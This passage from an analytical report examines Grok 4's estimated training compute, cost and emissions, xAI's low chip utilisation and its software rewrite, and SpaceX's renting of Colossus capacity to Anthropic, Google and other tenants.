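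GPU-hours would also be a natural unit for xAI, because a developer decides how many chips to assign to a job and for how long, and pays for them whether they are calculating or waiting. TBPN Digest likewise described the two halves as equal spending.

API prices are weaker evidence for a different part of the slide, the claim that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had equal pretraining. xAI charged the same for both models, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The cost of running a model depends largely on how many active parameters it has, so equal prices suggest that the two are about the same size. xAI may even have built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretrained model.

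Musk said that Grok 4 was based on "version six of our foundation model", but this shows whether Grok 4 had a new pretraining run only if Grok 3's version is known. Equal prices don't rule out a new and somewhat bigger run either, because a company may keep the old price for a larger model to win customers from its competitors.

### Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a separate analysis, it estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours. It based this figure on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

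The two figures are hard to reconcile. H100s running at full 16-bit speed would perform 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million GPU-hours, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies that xAI achieved 57% of peak throughput. That is above Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%, and utilization should be below average for a model with a large RL stage.

Epoch AI doesn't mention utilisation or number format in its explanation of the estimate. 57% of the 16-bit peak is the same speed as 29% of the 8-bit peak, which would be unremarkable if xAI trained in 8 bits. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 also implies high utilisation when compared with Buntz's 200 million hours, so the high ratio may have carried over from the earlier model. Alternatively, Epoch AI may have estimated the FLOP and the hours separately and never intended one to follow from the other.

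The difference affects the cost. Epoch AI's usual formula for converting training compute into dollars uses the 16-bit peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 350 million H100-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 an hour, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for Grok 4.

Epoch AI's FLOP total also leaves little room for RL, because it is only 0.4 × 10^26 higher than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. The total is rounded, so the true difference could be about twice as large, just enough for the 0.9 × 10^26 RL stage in the lower estimate. The hours fit the slide less well, because 200 million for pretraining and the same for RL would total 400 million. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) in a separate column, so its headline total may leave out some of the RL.

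The two estimates for Grok 4 differ by only about 1 × 10^26 FLOP, far less than the uncertainty in either. One includes less pretraining and more RL than the other, and these differences partly offset each other.

### Energy, cost and emissions

Epoch AI calculates the electricity for Grok 4 from the 246 million H100-hours. It starts from the H100's rated power and makes three adjustments.

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
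|---|---|---|
| The H100s at their rated power | 246 million hours × 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other computing equipment, such as switches | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average power draw, compared with the peak | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI's result is 310 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. The first two steps imply 1.42 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.3 kilowatts in SpaceX's filing. Epoch AI's general guide gives a lower allowance for cooling and power conversion, 1.08 for models published in 2025, based on Google's data centres. Using that figure would reduce the total to about 280 gigawatt-hours.

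Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run in two ways. The first multiplies the hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, which gives a median of $490 million. Because xAI owned its chips, the second estimates how much value they lost during the run and adds the cost of electricity, which also gives $490 million. Electricity accounts for around $40 million of the second estimate, assuming a price of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's range. Neither estimate includes salaries, training data or the experiments that preceded the run.

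Epoch AI estimates emissions by multiplying the electricity by 0.49 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, its figure for natural gas. The result is 154,000 tons, which Epoch AI rounds to 150,000. That is about as much as 10,800 Americans emit in a year.

The emissions estimate assumes that gas supplied all the power, which is probably wrong for much of Grok 3's pretraining. If Grok 4 reused that stage or repeated it on the same chips in 2024, part of its electricity came from the grid, because xAI's turbines could at first power only about half the chips. The Tennessee Valley Authority gets much of its electricity from nuclear plants, which would lower the emissions, but small turbines on trailers burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than large modern gas plants, which would raise them.

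Epoch AI also estimates that the training used about 750 million litres of water. Three-quarters of this is cooling water at the data centre, which Epoch calculated from an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour for all data centres, and the rest is water used in producing gas power. The true figure for a particular site may be far from this average, because cooling systems vary widely in how much water they evaporate.

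These results all increase with the number of GPU-hours. If the slide meant that RL and pretraining used equal GPU-hours, and pretraining took 200 million, the total of 400 million would raise Epoch AI's figures to about 510 gigawatt-hours, $800 million and 250,000 tons of CO2. RL would then have doubled the energy and cost but increased total FLOP by only a quarter to a third. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a model with a large RL stage.

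### Whether Grok 4 is still the largest known run

Grok 4 became the largest known training run because Grok 3 already held the record, and xAI added a large RL stage to the same amount of pretraining. By contrast, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, and estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. OpenAI would have had to dedicate around half of them to the run for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed them for users and experiments. Developers had also found that RL and better algorithms could improve a model more cheaply than further pretraining.

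A copy of Epoch AI's summary page from September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That page is out of date in at least one other way, because it lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, not Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's newer *Trends in AI* page, updated on November 5, doesn't name a largest training run.

Epoch AI says the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed sharply or developers have carried out larger runs without disclosing enough for Epoch AI to estimate them.

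The second explanation is more likely. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that a leading 2026 model took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to pretrain, which would be two to three times the estimates for Grok 4. Nesov thinks this figure probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly also to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The estimate is based on the hardware available to the companies and the size of model it could serve, not on company disclosures. You had expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

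Grok 4 remains the largest training run of a named model for which Epoch AI has estimated compute, but it is probably no longer the largest run anyone has done. By the end of 2026, several developers had far more chips than the 200,000 xAI used for Grok 4, and the leading models had improved a great deal since July 2025.

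## How efficiently the chips are used

A cluster's training compute depends on how many chips it has and how much useful arithmetic each one does. In spring 2026 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president, wrote in an internal memo that xAI's training performance was "embarrassingly low". A person who saw the memo told The Information that model FLOP utilisation (MFU) had been about 11% in recent weeks. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

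### The memo

Nicolls, who also runs SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, wrote the memo in April to announce a reorganisation of xAI's engineers. He told them that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and planned to improve its training performance significantly within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. That article doesn't give the 11% figure, which comes only from The Information's one source. xAI was aiming for 50%, with no published deadline, according to Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*.

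The measurement probably dates from April, since *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, a blog post by ypyl (2026), had summarised The Information's article by May 1. The Information applied the figure to all of xAI's roughly 500,000 chips. That total is consistent with the two sites combined, which had 450,000 chips if one counts only those SpaceX listed as online at Colossus 2, or 560,000 if one counts all those that would fit its reported capacity.

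A researcher at a rival developer told The Information that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to get above 40%, and called 11% appallingly low. Mujtaba says Meta's whole fleet reaches 43% and Google's reaches 46%. These figures look more like results for single pretraining runs, because Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022. A fleet also used for experiments and for serving users would have a lower average.

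Together AI, a company that rents out computing capacity, puts leading runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 at only about 20%. The number format may explain much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its model mostly in 8-bit numbers. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and its pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours, which works out to 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak or 17% of their 8-bit peak. If xAI also measured against the 8-bit peak, its 11% would equal 22% of the 16-bit peak. Neither news outlet reported which peak xAI used.

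### What an MFU of 11% means

MFU measures how much of the chips' peak computing power goes into the model's calculations, not the share of chips in use. Mujtaba confused the two by converting an MFU of 11% into roughly 60,000 working GPUs out of 550,000. A chip that is waiting for data is switched on, assigned to a job and drawing power, but it adds nothing to MFU. All the chips could have been in use around the clock at an MFU of 11%. If only 11% of them had been running, each at a respectable 40%, the fleet's MFU would have been just over 4%.

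MFU also depends heavily on the type of work. Reinforcement learning (RL) and answering users both lower it, because the model generates one token at a time. Together AI says utilisation is often in single digits when models answer users. Small experiments leave chips idle between jobs. In the table's invented example, a fleet averages 11% even though its main pretraining run goes well.

| Work | Share of the fleet | MFU | Contribution to the average |
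|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15% | 40% | 6.0 points |
| RL | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Answering users | 25% | 5% | 1.25 points |
| Small experiments | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Idle or in testing | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | | 11% |

This explanation may be too generous to xAI. Engineers usually calculate MFU for one training job at a time, and Nicolls was writing about training performance. If the 11% is an average over training jobs only, idle chips and chips answering users' questions can't explain it, although RL still could. Nicolls also knew what the chips were doing, and would have had little reason to call the result embarrassing if a normal mix of work accounted for it.

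Some of the measured activity may not have been useful either. According to a second-hand summary by ypyl, some teams reran tests they had already completed to report better usage. This is a common problem with utilisation targets, because repeating a finished job raises utilisation without contributing anything to a model.

The memo's 11% is weak evidence of how efficiently xAI trained Grok 3 more than a year earlier. The lowest of xAI's claims for Grok 3 is that it took ten times the compute of Grok 2. If that claim and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 are right, xAI would have needed to average 42% of the chips' 16-bit peak to train Grok 3 in the reported 200 million GPU-hours, or about 29% if all 100,000 chips had worked for the full four months available. These rates are roughly three to four times the memo's, though both depend on xAI's own claim of a tenfold increase.

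### How a large cluster loses time

Even a good training run uses less than half of its chips' peak speed. Some of the loss happens inside each chip, which has to fetch numbers from memory and do minor operations that its fastest circuits can't handle. The rest comes from coordinating many thousands of chips, and it tends to grow with their number.

Each training step waits for the slowest chip, so one chip that overheats and runs 10% slower makes the step 11% longer for all of them. If each chip had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being slow in any given step, a run on 1,000 chips would have a slow chip in 1% of its steps, and a run on 100,000 chips would have one in 63%.

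**Network delays.** The chips also take time to exchange corrections after each step. If 500 chips share a model with a trillion parameters, each chip holds 2 billion parameters and 4 gigabytes of corrections. It has to send about twice that much data, which takes 0.16 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. That delay is tolerable in a step lasting several seconds, and the chips can send part of the data while they are still calculating.

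Mixture-of-experts models create more traffic because each token's data has to travel to the right sub-networks and back in layer after layer. The calculation can't continue until the data arrives. ypyl mentions limited bandwidth and network latency, the delay before data arrives, among the reasons for xAI's low figure.

**Failures and restarts.** When a chip or cable fails, the whole training run usually stops, reloads its last saved state and repeats the work done since then. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 110,000 chips would stop about every half hour. If it saved its state every ten minutes and took five minutes to restart, it would lose about ten minutes to each failure, or a third of the available time. Developers reduce this loss by saving more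 often and keeping spare chips ready. Meta lost less than 10% of its available time during the Llama 3.1 run.

**Pipeline gaps.** Developers often divide a large model's layers into stages and place each stage on a different group of chips. They cut each batch of training data into pieces, which pass through the stages like cars on an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last piece is finished. In the simplest arrangement, the idle time is:

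idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (pieces + stages − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 pieces, the chips are idle 19% of the time. If the developer doubles the number of chips by adding copies of the model but keeps the batch size the same, each copy gets only 32 pieces and the idle share rises to 32%. Better schedules reduce the idle time, but a larger cluster still needs larger batches to keep its chips busy, and beyond some batch size the model learns less from each token.

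These losses compound. If the chips reach 60% of their peak while calculating, and network delays, pipeline gaps and failures each take 12% of what remains, MFU is 41%. If each takes 43%, MFU is 11%, so a cluster can fall to xAI's level without any single disastrous fault.

Researchers' working habits also lower utilisation. The Information describes training as "bursty", since researchers use many chips at once and then far fewer while they study the results and decide what to try next. It also reports that xAI has a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends. If that reputation is deserved, software and the way work is organised are more likely causes of low utilisation than badly installed hardware.

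Other developers have also found very large runs difficult. Lockwood spent a year supporting a massive training run at Microsoft and discusses it in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026). OpenAI used the full capability of a huge new supercomputer there to train a successor to GPT-4, but Lockwood writes that the model "wasn't very good". The result did not justify the effort of running so many chips together. A developer that reaches this conclusion will split its cluster among smaller jobs, which are easier to run but leave more idle time between them.

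### The mixed chips at Colossus 1

Low MFU has been offered as part of the reason xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* drew on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which blamed the low MFU on the site's mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s. xAI had installed whatever Nvidia could supply at the time. In a training run, the faster GB200s would finish each step early and wait for the H100s. Answering users' questions doesn't require the chips to stay synchronized, so the mixture would matter much less to Anthropic.

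Faster chips do lose time waiting for slower ones, but the loss is too small to explain an MFU of 11%. Only the 30,000 GB200s would have to wait, since the H200 is no faster than the H100. If every chip received the same amount of work, each GB200 would contribute as much as one H100 instead of 2.5, and the site would deliver 230,000 H100-equivalents instead of 275,000. This 16% loss would lower an MFU of 40% to about 33%. xAI could avoid most of it by giving the GB200s more work per step, or all of it by using them for something else. Engineers also have to tune the software separately for each chip generation, which adds work.

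Tom's Hardware also attributes the 11% to Colossus 1 alone, whereas The Information applied it to about 500,000 chips, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 has. Colossus 1 accounted for at most a third of xAI's total peak speed in April. Even if it had done no useful work while Colossus 2 ran at 40%, the fleet average would have been about 27%. So if the 11% covers the whole fleet, Colossus 2 must have been performing badly too.

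xAI trained both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, so the Tom's Hardware headline claim that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok" is wrong about the site's history. Grok 3 isn't a fair test of the mix of chip types, though, because xAI finished pretraining it about six months before Epoch AI's records show any GB200s at the site. Its training run shows that 100,000 of the older chips could work together on a leading model. In September 2025, with the GB200s installed, SemiAnalysis still called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", leaving aside Google's linked sites. That describes how xAI had connected the chips, but it doesn't establish how efficiently all three types could share a run.

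Colossus 2 also mixes chip types, although Tom's Hardware describes every GPU there as identical. IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026) ("Musk shows off SpaceXAI's computing power, aims to join the industry leaders in six months") reports that Musk's September count included both GB200s and GB300s, and Epoch AI also estimates that the site uses two types of chip. The two are about equally fast, so combining them would cause little idle time, and xAI has enough GB300s to fill a very large run with them alone. The racks at Colossus 2 are a clearer advantage for training, because each connects 72 chips with very fast links, while a standard H100 server connects only eight.

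### Rewriting the software

xAI's main response to low utilisation has been to replace its software. In May 2026 Musk wrote that version 1.0 of a new training system in C, a programming language that gives engineers close control of the hardware, was nearly complete. He said it would match the layout of a cluster of 220,000 GB300s exactly and could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's widely used software for programming AI chips. Musk also confirmed that xAI would use it for Grok 5, according to International Business Times Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster*.

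Changing the programming language would not by itself make training much faster. Engineers write JAX programs in Python, which is slow, but JAX translates the heavy calculations into code for the chips before they run. The larger gains would come from designing the software for one particular machine. xAI can decide which chip holds which part of the model, and time each data transfer so that it happens during a calculation. General-purpose software has to work on many clusters, so it can't be tailored as closely to any one of them. But xAI has to maintain its custom software itself and adapt it to each new generation of chips.

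The new system relies heavily on pipeline stages, which suits the layout of Colossus 2. Each stage passes only its results to the next, so the method needs less traffic than most other ways of dividing a model. A run on 220,000 chips would have to span two of the site's 110,000-chip blocks. Pipeline stages would keep traffic between the blocks low but would cause the idle time described above.

Software cannot push a chip past 100% of its peak speed, so the largest possible speed-up is 100% divided by the starting MFU. Musk's factor of ten would therefore require a starting MFU of 10% or less.

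| Starting MFU | Speed-up at 100% MFU (the limit) | Speed-up at 50% MFU (xAI's target) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 10 times |
| 11% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |

A tenfold speed-up from a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11% would require an MFU of 110%, which is impossible because 100% is the chips' theoretical peak. If the rewrite removed 90% of the wasted time, training would be only five times as fast. A developer already at 40% MFU could make training at most 2.5 times as fast.

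The claim could still be true in a narrower sense. If xAI's JAX software used only 5% of the GB300s' peak speed, reaching the 50% target would make training ten times as fast, but most of that gain would come from fixing an unusually poor starting point. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can also double the speed, so going from 11% of the 16-bit peak to 50% of the 8-bit peak would be a ninefold gain. The GB300 is faster still with 4-bit numbers, and Together AI counts 4-bit training among the ways to get more from existing hardware. But JAX programs can also use shorter numbers, so a gain from using them wouldn't show that C was better.

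A better algorithm could also exceed the limit in the table by reducing the arithmetic needed for the same result. That would speed up training without raising MFU, and it would lower the model's training compute.

In June, Musk promised to rewrite all the software for training models and running them (inference) in about three months, according to Дорошенко's *Прощавай, Python* ("Goodbye, Python"). On November 10, he announced in a post that xAI had "dumped JAX/SGLang", the latter an open-source program for running finished models, and rewritten "the entire RL and inference stack from scratch" in C and C++. The post, quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, also says that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning (RL).

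Musk did not say in that post whether Grok 4.8's pretraining used the new software. A rewrite could help RL most, because utilisation there starts so low. If the model generated its attempts at 8% of the chips' peak speed, as the price-based estimate for Grok 4 assumed, higher utilisation could make that step at most 12.5 times faster. Without a change to the number format or the algorithm, a tenfold gain would require 80% utilisation, which is very unlikely for that kind of work.

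Musk gave Starlink's engineers some of the credit, saying their software for moving large volumes of data between space and the ground was well suited to AI training, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Experience with data traffic could help with network delays, though it has less bearing on how well each chip calculates. Musk also named the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer to develop, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

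As these outlets reported them, neither the May nor the November announcement included a measured speed or a new MFU figure. International Business Times UK points out that rewriting software doesn't automatically make a model run faster. To test the claim, outsiders would need the active parameters, training tokens, chip-hours and number format of one run with the old software and one with the new.

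## How much of the clusters is rented to other companies

xAI's share of the computing capacity at the two sites has shrunk since May 2026, when SpaceX began renting capacity to other AI developers. By December, tenants were probably paying for 60% to 85% of the total. The prices of the main contracts are public, but the number of chips is public for only two customers. For the others, it has to be worked out from the price.

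### The contracts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first large customer. It announced on May 6, 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1. Two weeks later, SpaceX's registration statement gave a price of $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both sites through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

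Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs, according to SpaceX's final prospectus as reported in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* ("SpaceX rents 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic for 1.25 billion a month"). Colossus 1 has 230,000, so about 95,000 must be at Colossus 2. These are probably GB200s, because Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would scale up on GB200s there, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion per year*, a forum copy of an Axios article. In that case, Anthropic would have most of the first cluster at Colossus 2. Some early coverage missed the GPUs at Colossus 2. Techopedia, for example, repeated a figure of around 220,000 GPUs for both sites together, which makes the price per chip look almost 50% higher than it is.

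| Customer | Capacity | Monthly payment | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May contracts) | All of Colossus 1, about 95,000 chips at Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 |
| Reflection AI | GB300s at Colossus 2, number undisclosed | $150 million | July 2026 to end of 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Unnamed customer | Undisclosed | $1.11 billion | From December 1, 2026 |

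Reflection AI, a startup founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, plans to release its models openly. It got immediate access to GB300s when it signed in June, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* summarises a SpaceX filing of June 5 that gives Google's terms. If SpaceX delivers less capacity than it promised, Google can accept the smaller amount and pay proportionately less.

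SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, disclosed the fourth contract at a conference in September without naming the customer (*SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer*, The News International, 2026). The four contracts total $41.1 billion a year, according to *SpaceX добавила себе ещё $13,3 млрд в год на дата-центрах* ("SpaceX added another $13.3 billion a year from data centres", 2026).

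Cursor, a coding assistant, was at first another outside user of the clusters. Ubirata Online's *SpaceX signs compute deal with open-source AI startup Reflection*, a repost of a CNBC report, lists it among SpaceX's computing customers in June. By then SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase in August. Cursor's work now competes with Grok's for the capacity SpaceX doesn't rent out.

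In July, SpaceX was also negotiating a contract with the Pentagon that could be worth billions of dollars, but the deal was not final when Fortune (2026) reported on it.

The contracts end in 2029, but either side can leave earlier with 90 days' notice. That option begins after the first three months for Reflection and for Anthropic's May contracts, and after December 31, 2026 for Google. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, although the three customers would pay more than $80 billion over the full terms. The $14.1 billion is close to what they would owe before they could first leave.

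### How much more Anthropic has rented

Anthropic has since rented much more. Its filings for a planned share sale show that its payments to SpaceX could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and $120.5 billion in total through 2029, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. The monthly figure is $1.85 billion more than in the May contracts.

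The unnamed customer may therefore be Anthropic. Its contract starts in the same month and would account for $1.11 billion of the increase. That leaves about $0.74 billion a month unexplained, some of which may come from extra capacity that Anthropic was probably already renting by September. SpaceX's third-quarter results show that one customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue, while the May contracts account for only $3.75 billion a quarter.

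The $41.1 billion total in September is a problem for this explanation because it exactly equals the sum of the four known contracts, so it can't include a fifth that was already running. SpaceX may have left a contract out of the total, though. If the unnamed customer is someone else, SpaceX has rented out even more than the figures below assume.

### Rental revenue

SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, before the rentals began. Revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, including $1.6 billion from the new contracts, and to $7.56 billion in the third. Anthropic and Reflection together accounted for about $5.5 billion of third-quarter revenue, or about 73%. Google had not yet started making its full payments.

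Much less came from SpaceX's own AI products. Johnsen said revenue from AI services and infrastructure would have grown 192% over the previous quarter without Cursor, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. This implies that Cursor added about $0.6 billion. Subtracting revenue from Cursor and the two tenants leaves about $0.9 billion for Grok and everything else in the category.

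The AI business made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, after a loss of $2.5 billion in the first. It also spent $16.4 billion on new equipment and buildings, three times what the tenants paid. From December, Anthropic, Google and Reflection are due to pay a total of about $12.5 billion a quarter, which would cover about 75% of that spending at the third-quarter rate.

### What is left for Grok

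To estimate xAI's share, we can subtract the rented chips from the total, counting both in H100-equivalents. The estimate rests on five assumptions:

- The two sites had 1.65 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, based on Musk's September chip counts, or 2.2 million if the 220,000 GB300s he expected a week later were also working. For the summer, the lower figure is 1.4 million, from Epoch AI's June estimate.
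- Anthropic's May contracts cover 510,000 H100-equivalents: 275,000 at Colossus 1 and 95,000 GB200s at Colossus 2.
- Google's 110,000 chips are at Colossus 2, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. They are therefore Blackwell chips, equal to 275,000 H100s.
- Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google, about $8,400 a month, and so does Anthropic for everything beyond its May contracts.
- The unnamed customer is Anthropic.

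| Millions of H100-equivalents | July–September 2026 | October–November 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites | 1.4–1.65 | 1.65–2.2 | 1.65–2.2 |
| Anthropic, May contracts | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Anthropic, later contracts | 0.13 | 0.13–0.22 | 0.55 |
| Google | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Reflection AI | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Left for SpaceX's own use | 0.7–1.0 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.3–0.8 |

The price per chip is the weakest assumption. Anthropic's May contracts cost about $30 billion a year per gigawatt of chips, while Google's costs about $50 billion. In October, Brett Winton of ARK Investment Management put SpaceX's contracts above $50 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that Google's price is the better guide to the later contracts. If Anthropic's later contracts instead had the same price per H100-equivalent as its first, they would cover about 200,000 more H100-equivalents, and SpaceX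 would have almost nothing left at the low end of the range.

If the unnamed customer is a separate company, tenants would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December. That is slightly more than the lower total for the two sites, so some of the additional GB300s would have to be running by then. SpaceX would have at most half a million H100-equivalents left for its own use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 551,000 to 700,000. That was already the lowest of the five leading developers it compared, and about a third of OpenAI's 1.74 million. A year later the two sites had about three or four times their earlier capacity, but the amount left for xAI could be either half of what it used in December 2025 or only slightly more than it used then.

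xAI can use only part of the remaining capacity for training, because it also uses those chips to serve Grok users, run Cursor's models and test new ideas. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly evenly between serving users and research, including training. Grok has fewer users, so a reasonable guess is that xAI uses a quarter to a half of its remaining capacity to serve users. That would leave between 150,000 and 600,000 H100-equivalents for research and training in December. A three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP needs just over 300,000, near the middle of that range.

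These figures could soon be out of date. If xAI doubles Colossus 2 in January 2027, as Musk has forecast, the site will gain about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than tenants are renting now. How much of this goes to Grok depends on whether SpaceX rents out the new chips too. SpaceX could also take back chips it already rents out, but with 90 days' notice from December 31, the earliest it could end Google's contract is around the end of March.

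### Spare capacity or a sign of trouble

SpaceX presents the rentals as a way to earn money from chips it doesn't need. In its May filing, it said it had "sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models" and for its customers, and that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2. In this view, xAI built faster than it could use the chips, and the rent helps pay for the next expansion. The short payback time that Johnsen reported supports the financial argument.

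Critics see the rentals as a sign that xAI couldn't make good use of what it had built or had fallen behind its competitors. The first Anthropic contract came weeks after Nicolls's memo, which contained both complaints. KSL describes the AI division as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab, and Grok as overshadowed by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX lists Anthropic among its main competitors in its prospectus, so it is helping a rival overcome a shortage of chips.

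Both explanations probably applied in May. xAI had more chips than it could use efficiently, and Anthropic was willing to pay a high price for them. By October, the claim that SpaceX rents out only spare capacity had become harder to defend. Musk told investors that the company had tried to free more of its own chips for training by moving the work of answering users' questions to other providers, but found no capacity available anywhere. SpaceX was therefore short of chips for training while renting out roughly half of its capacity.

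Musk had a reason to emphasise the shortage, which supports the price of SpaceX's main AI product. On the same call he said SpaceX could rent out its chips "several times over". Even so, a company that put its own models first could have rented out less.

In October 2026 xAI also decided to use rival companies' models for some requests to Grok Bot, a service it had built Colossus to provide. This could save chips for training, in line with the search for outside capacity that Musk described. It could also mean that the rival models answered those requests better.

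When rents are this high, a developer with a weaker model may earn more from a chip by renting it out than by using it, so renting out chips does not by itself prove that a developer has failed. Meta, which has also been trying to catch up with the leading developers, was reportedly in talks in July over a lease to Anthropic worth up to $10 billion. According to Asianet Newsable, SpaceX prefers short contracts at close to current market prices because it expects better software to make its computing capacity more valuable. The notice periods would let SpaceX take the chips back for Grok if xAI's models improved enough to justify it.

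### What the tenants do with the chips

When xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024, the size of the cluster was a good guide to the largest model xAI could train. It no longer is, because other companies now rent capacity there. By December 2026, Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the two sites, more than SpaceX kept for itself, so a tenant may be doing the largest training run at Colossus.

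Anthropic had enough chips for such a run even before its December expansion. Its 95,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in three months at an MFU of 40%, compared with the 4 to 6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 4. The chips appear to be in a single cluster, which would make them easier to use together. But having enough chips is not evidence that Anthropic trained a model on them.

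Most of the public evidence suggests that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve users rather than to train models. Anthropic said in its May announcement that the site would add capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) says the site's capacity is for both training and inference, but does not name any model trained there. SpaceX's filings are unlikely to settle the question, since Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data under the contract and SpaceX has little reason to report how Anthropic uses the site.

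It is also unclear what Google uses its rented chips for. It rents 110,000 GPUs, as many as one block at Colossus 2 holds, so SpaceX could have given it a complete cluster suitable for a large training run. However, Google doesn't need Colossus to train a leading model. It already owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, which could also use the rented chips.

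Reflection is the only tenant with a named model linked to the site. It reportedly trained its Beam model at Colossus, and had not released a leading open model when it signed the contract in June, according to Quartz (2026). If Reflection trained Beam only on the chips it rents there, the run cannot have been especially large. At Google's price, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GB300s. Running continuously from July through November at an MFU of 40%, they would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at most half of the estimated total for Grok 4.

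## What is known of the Grok models trained on Colossus 2

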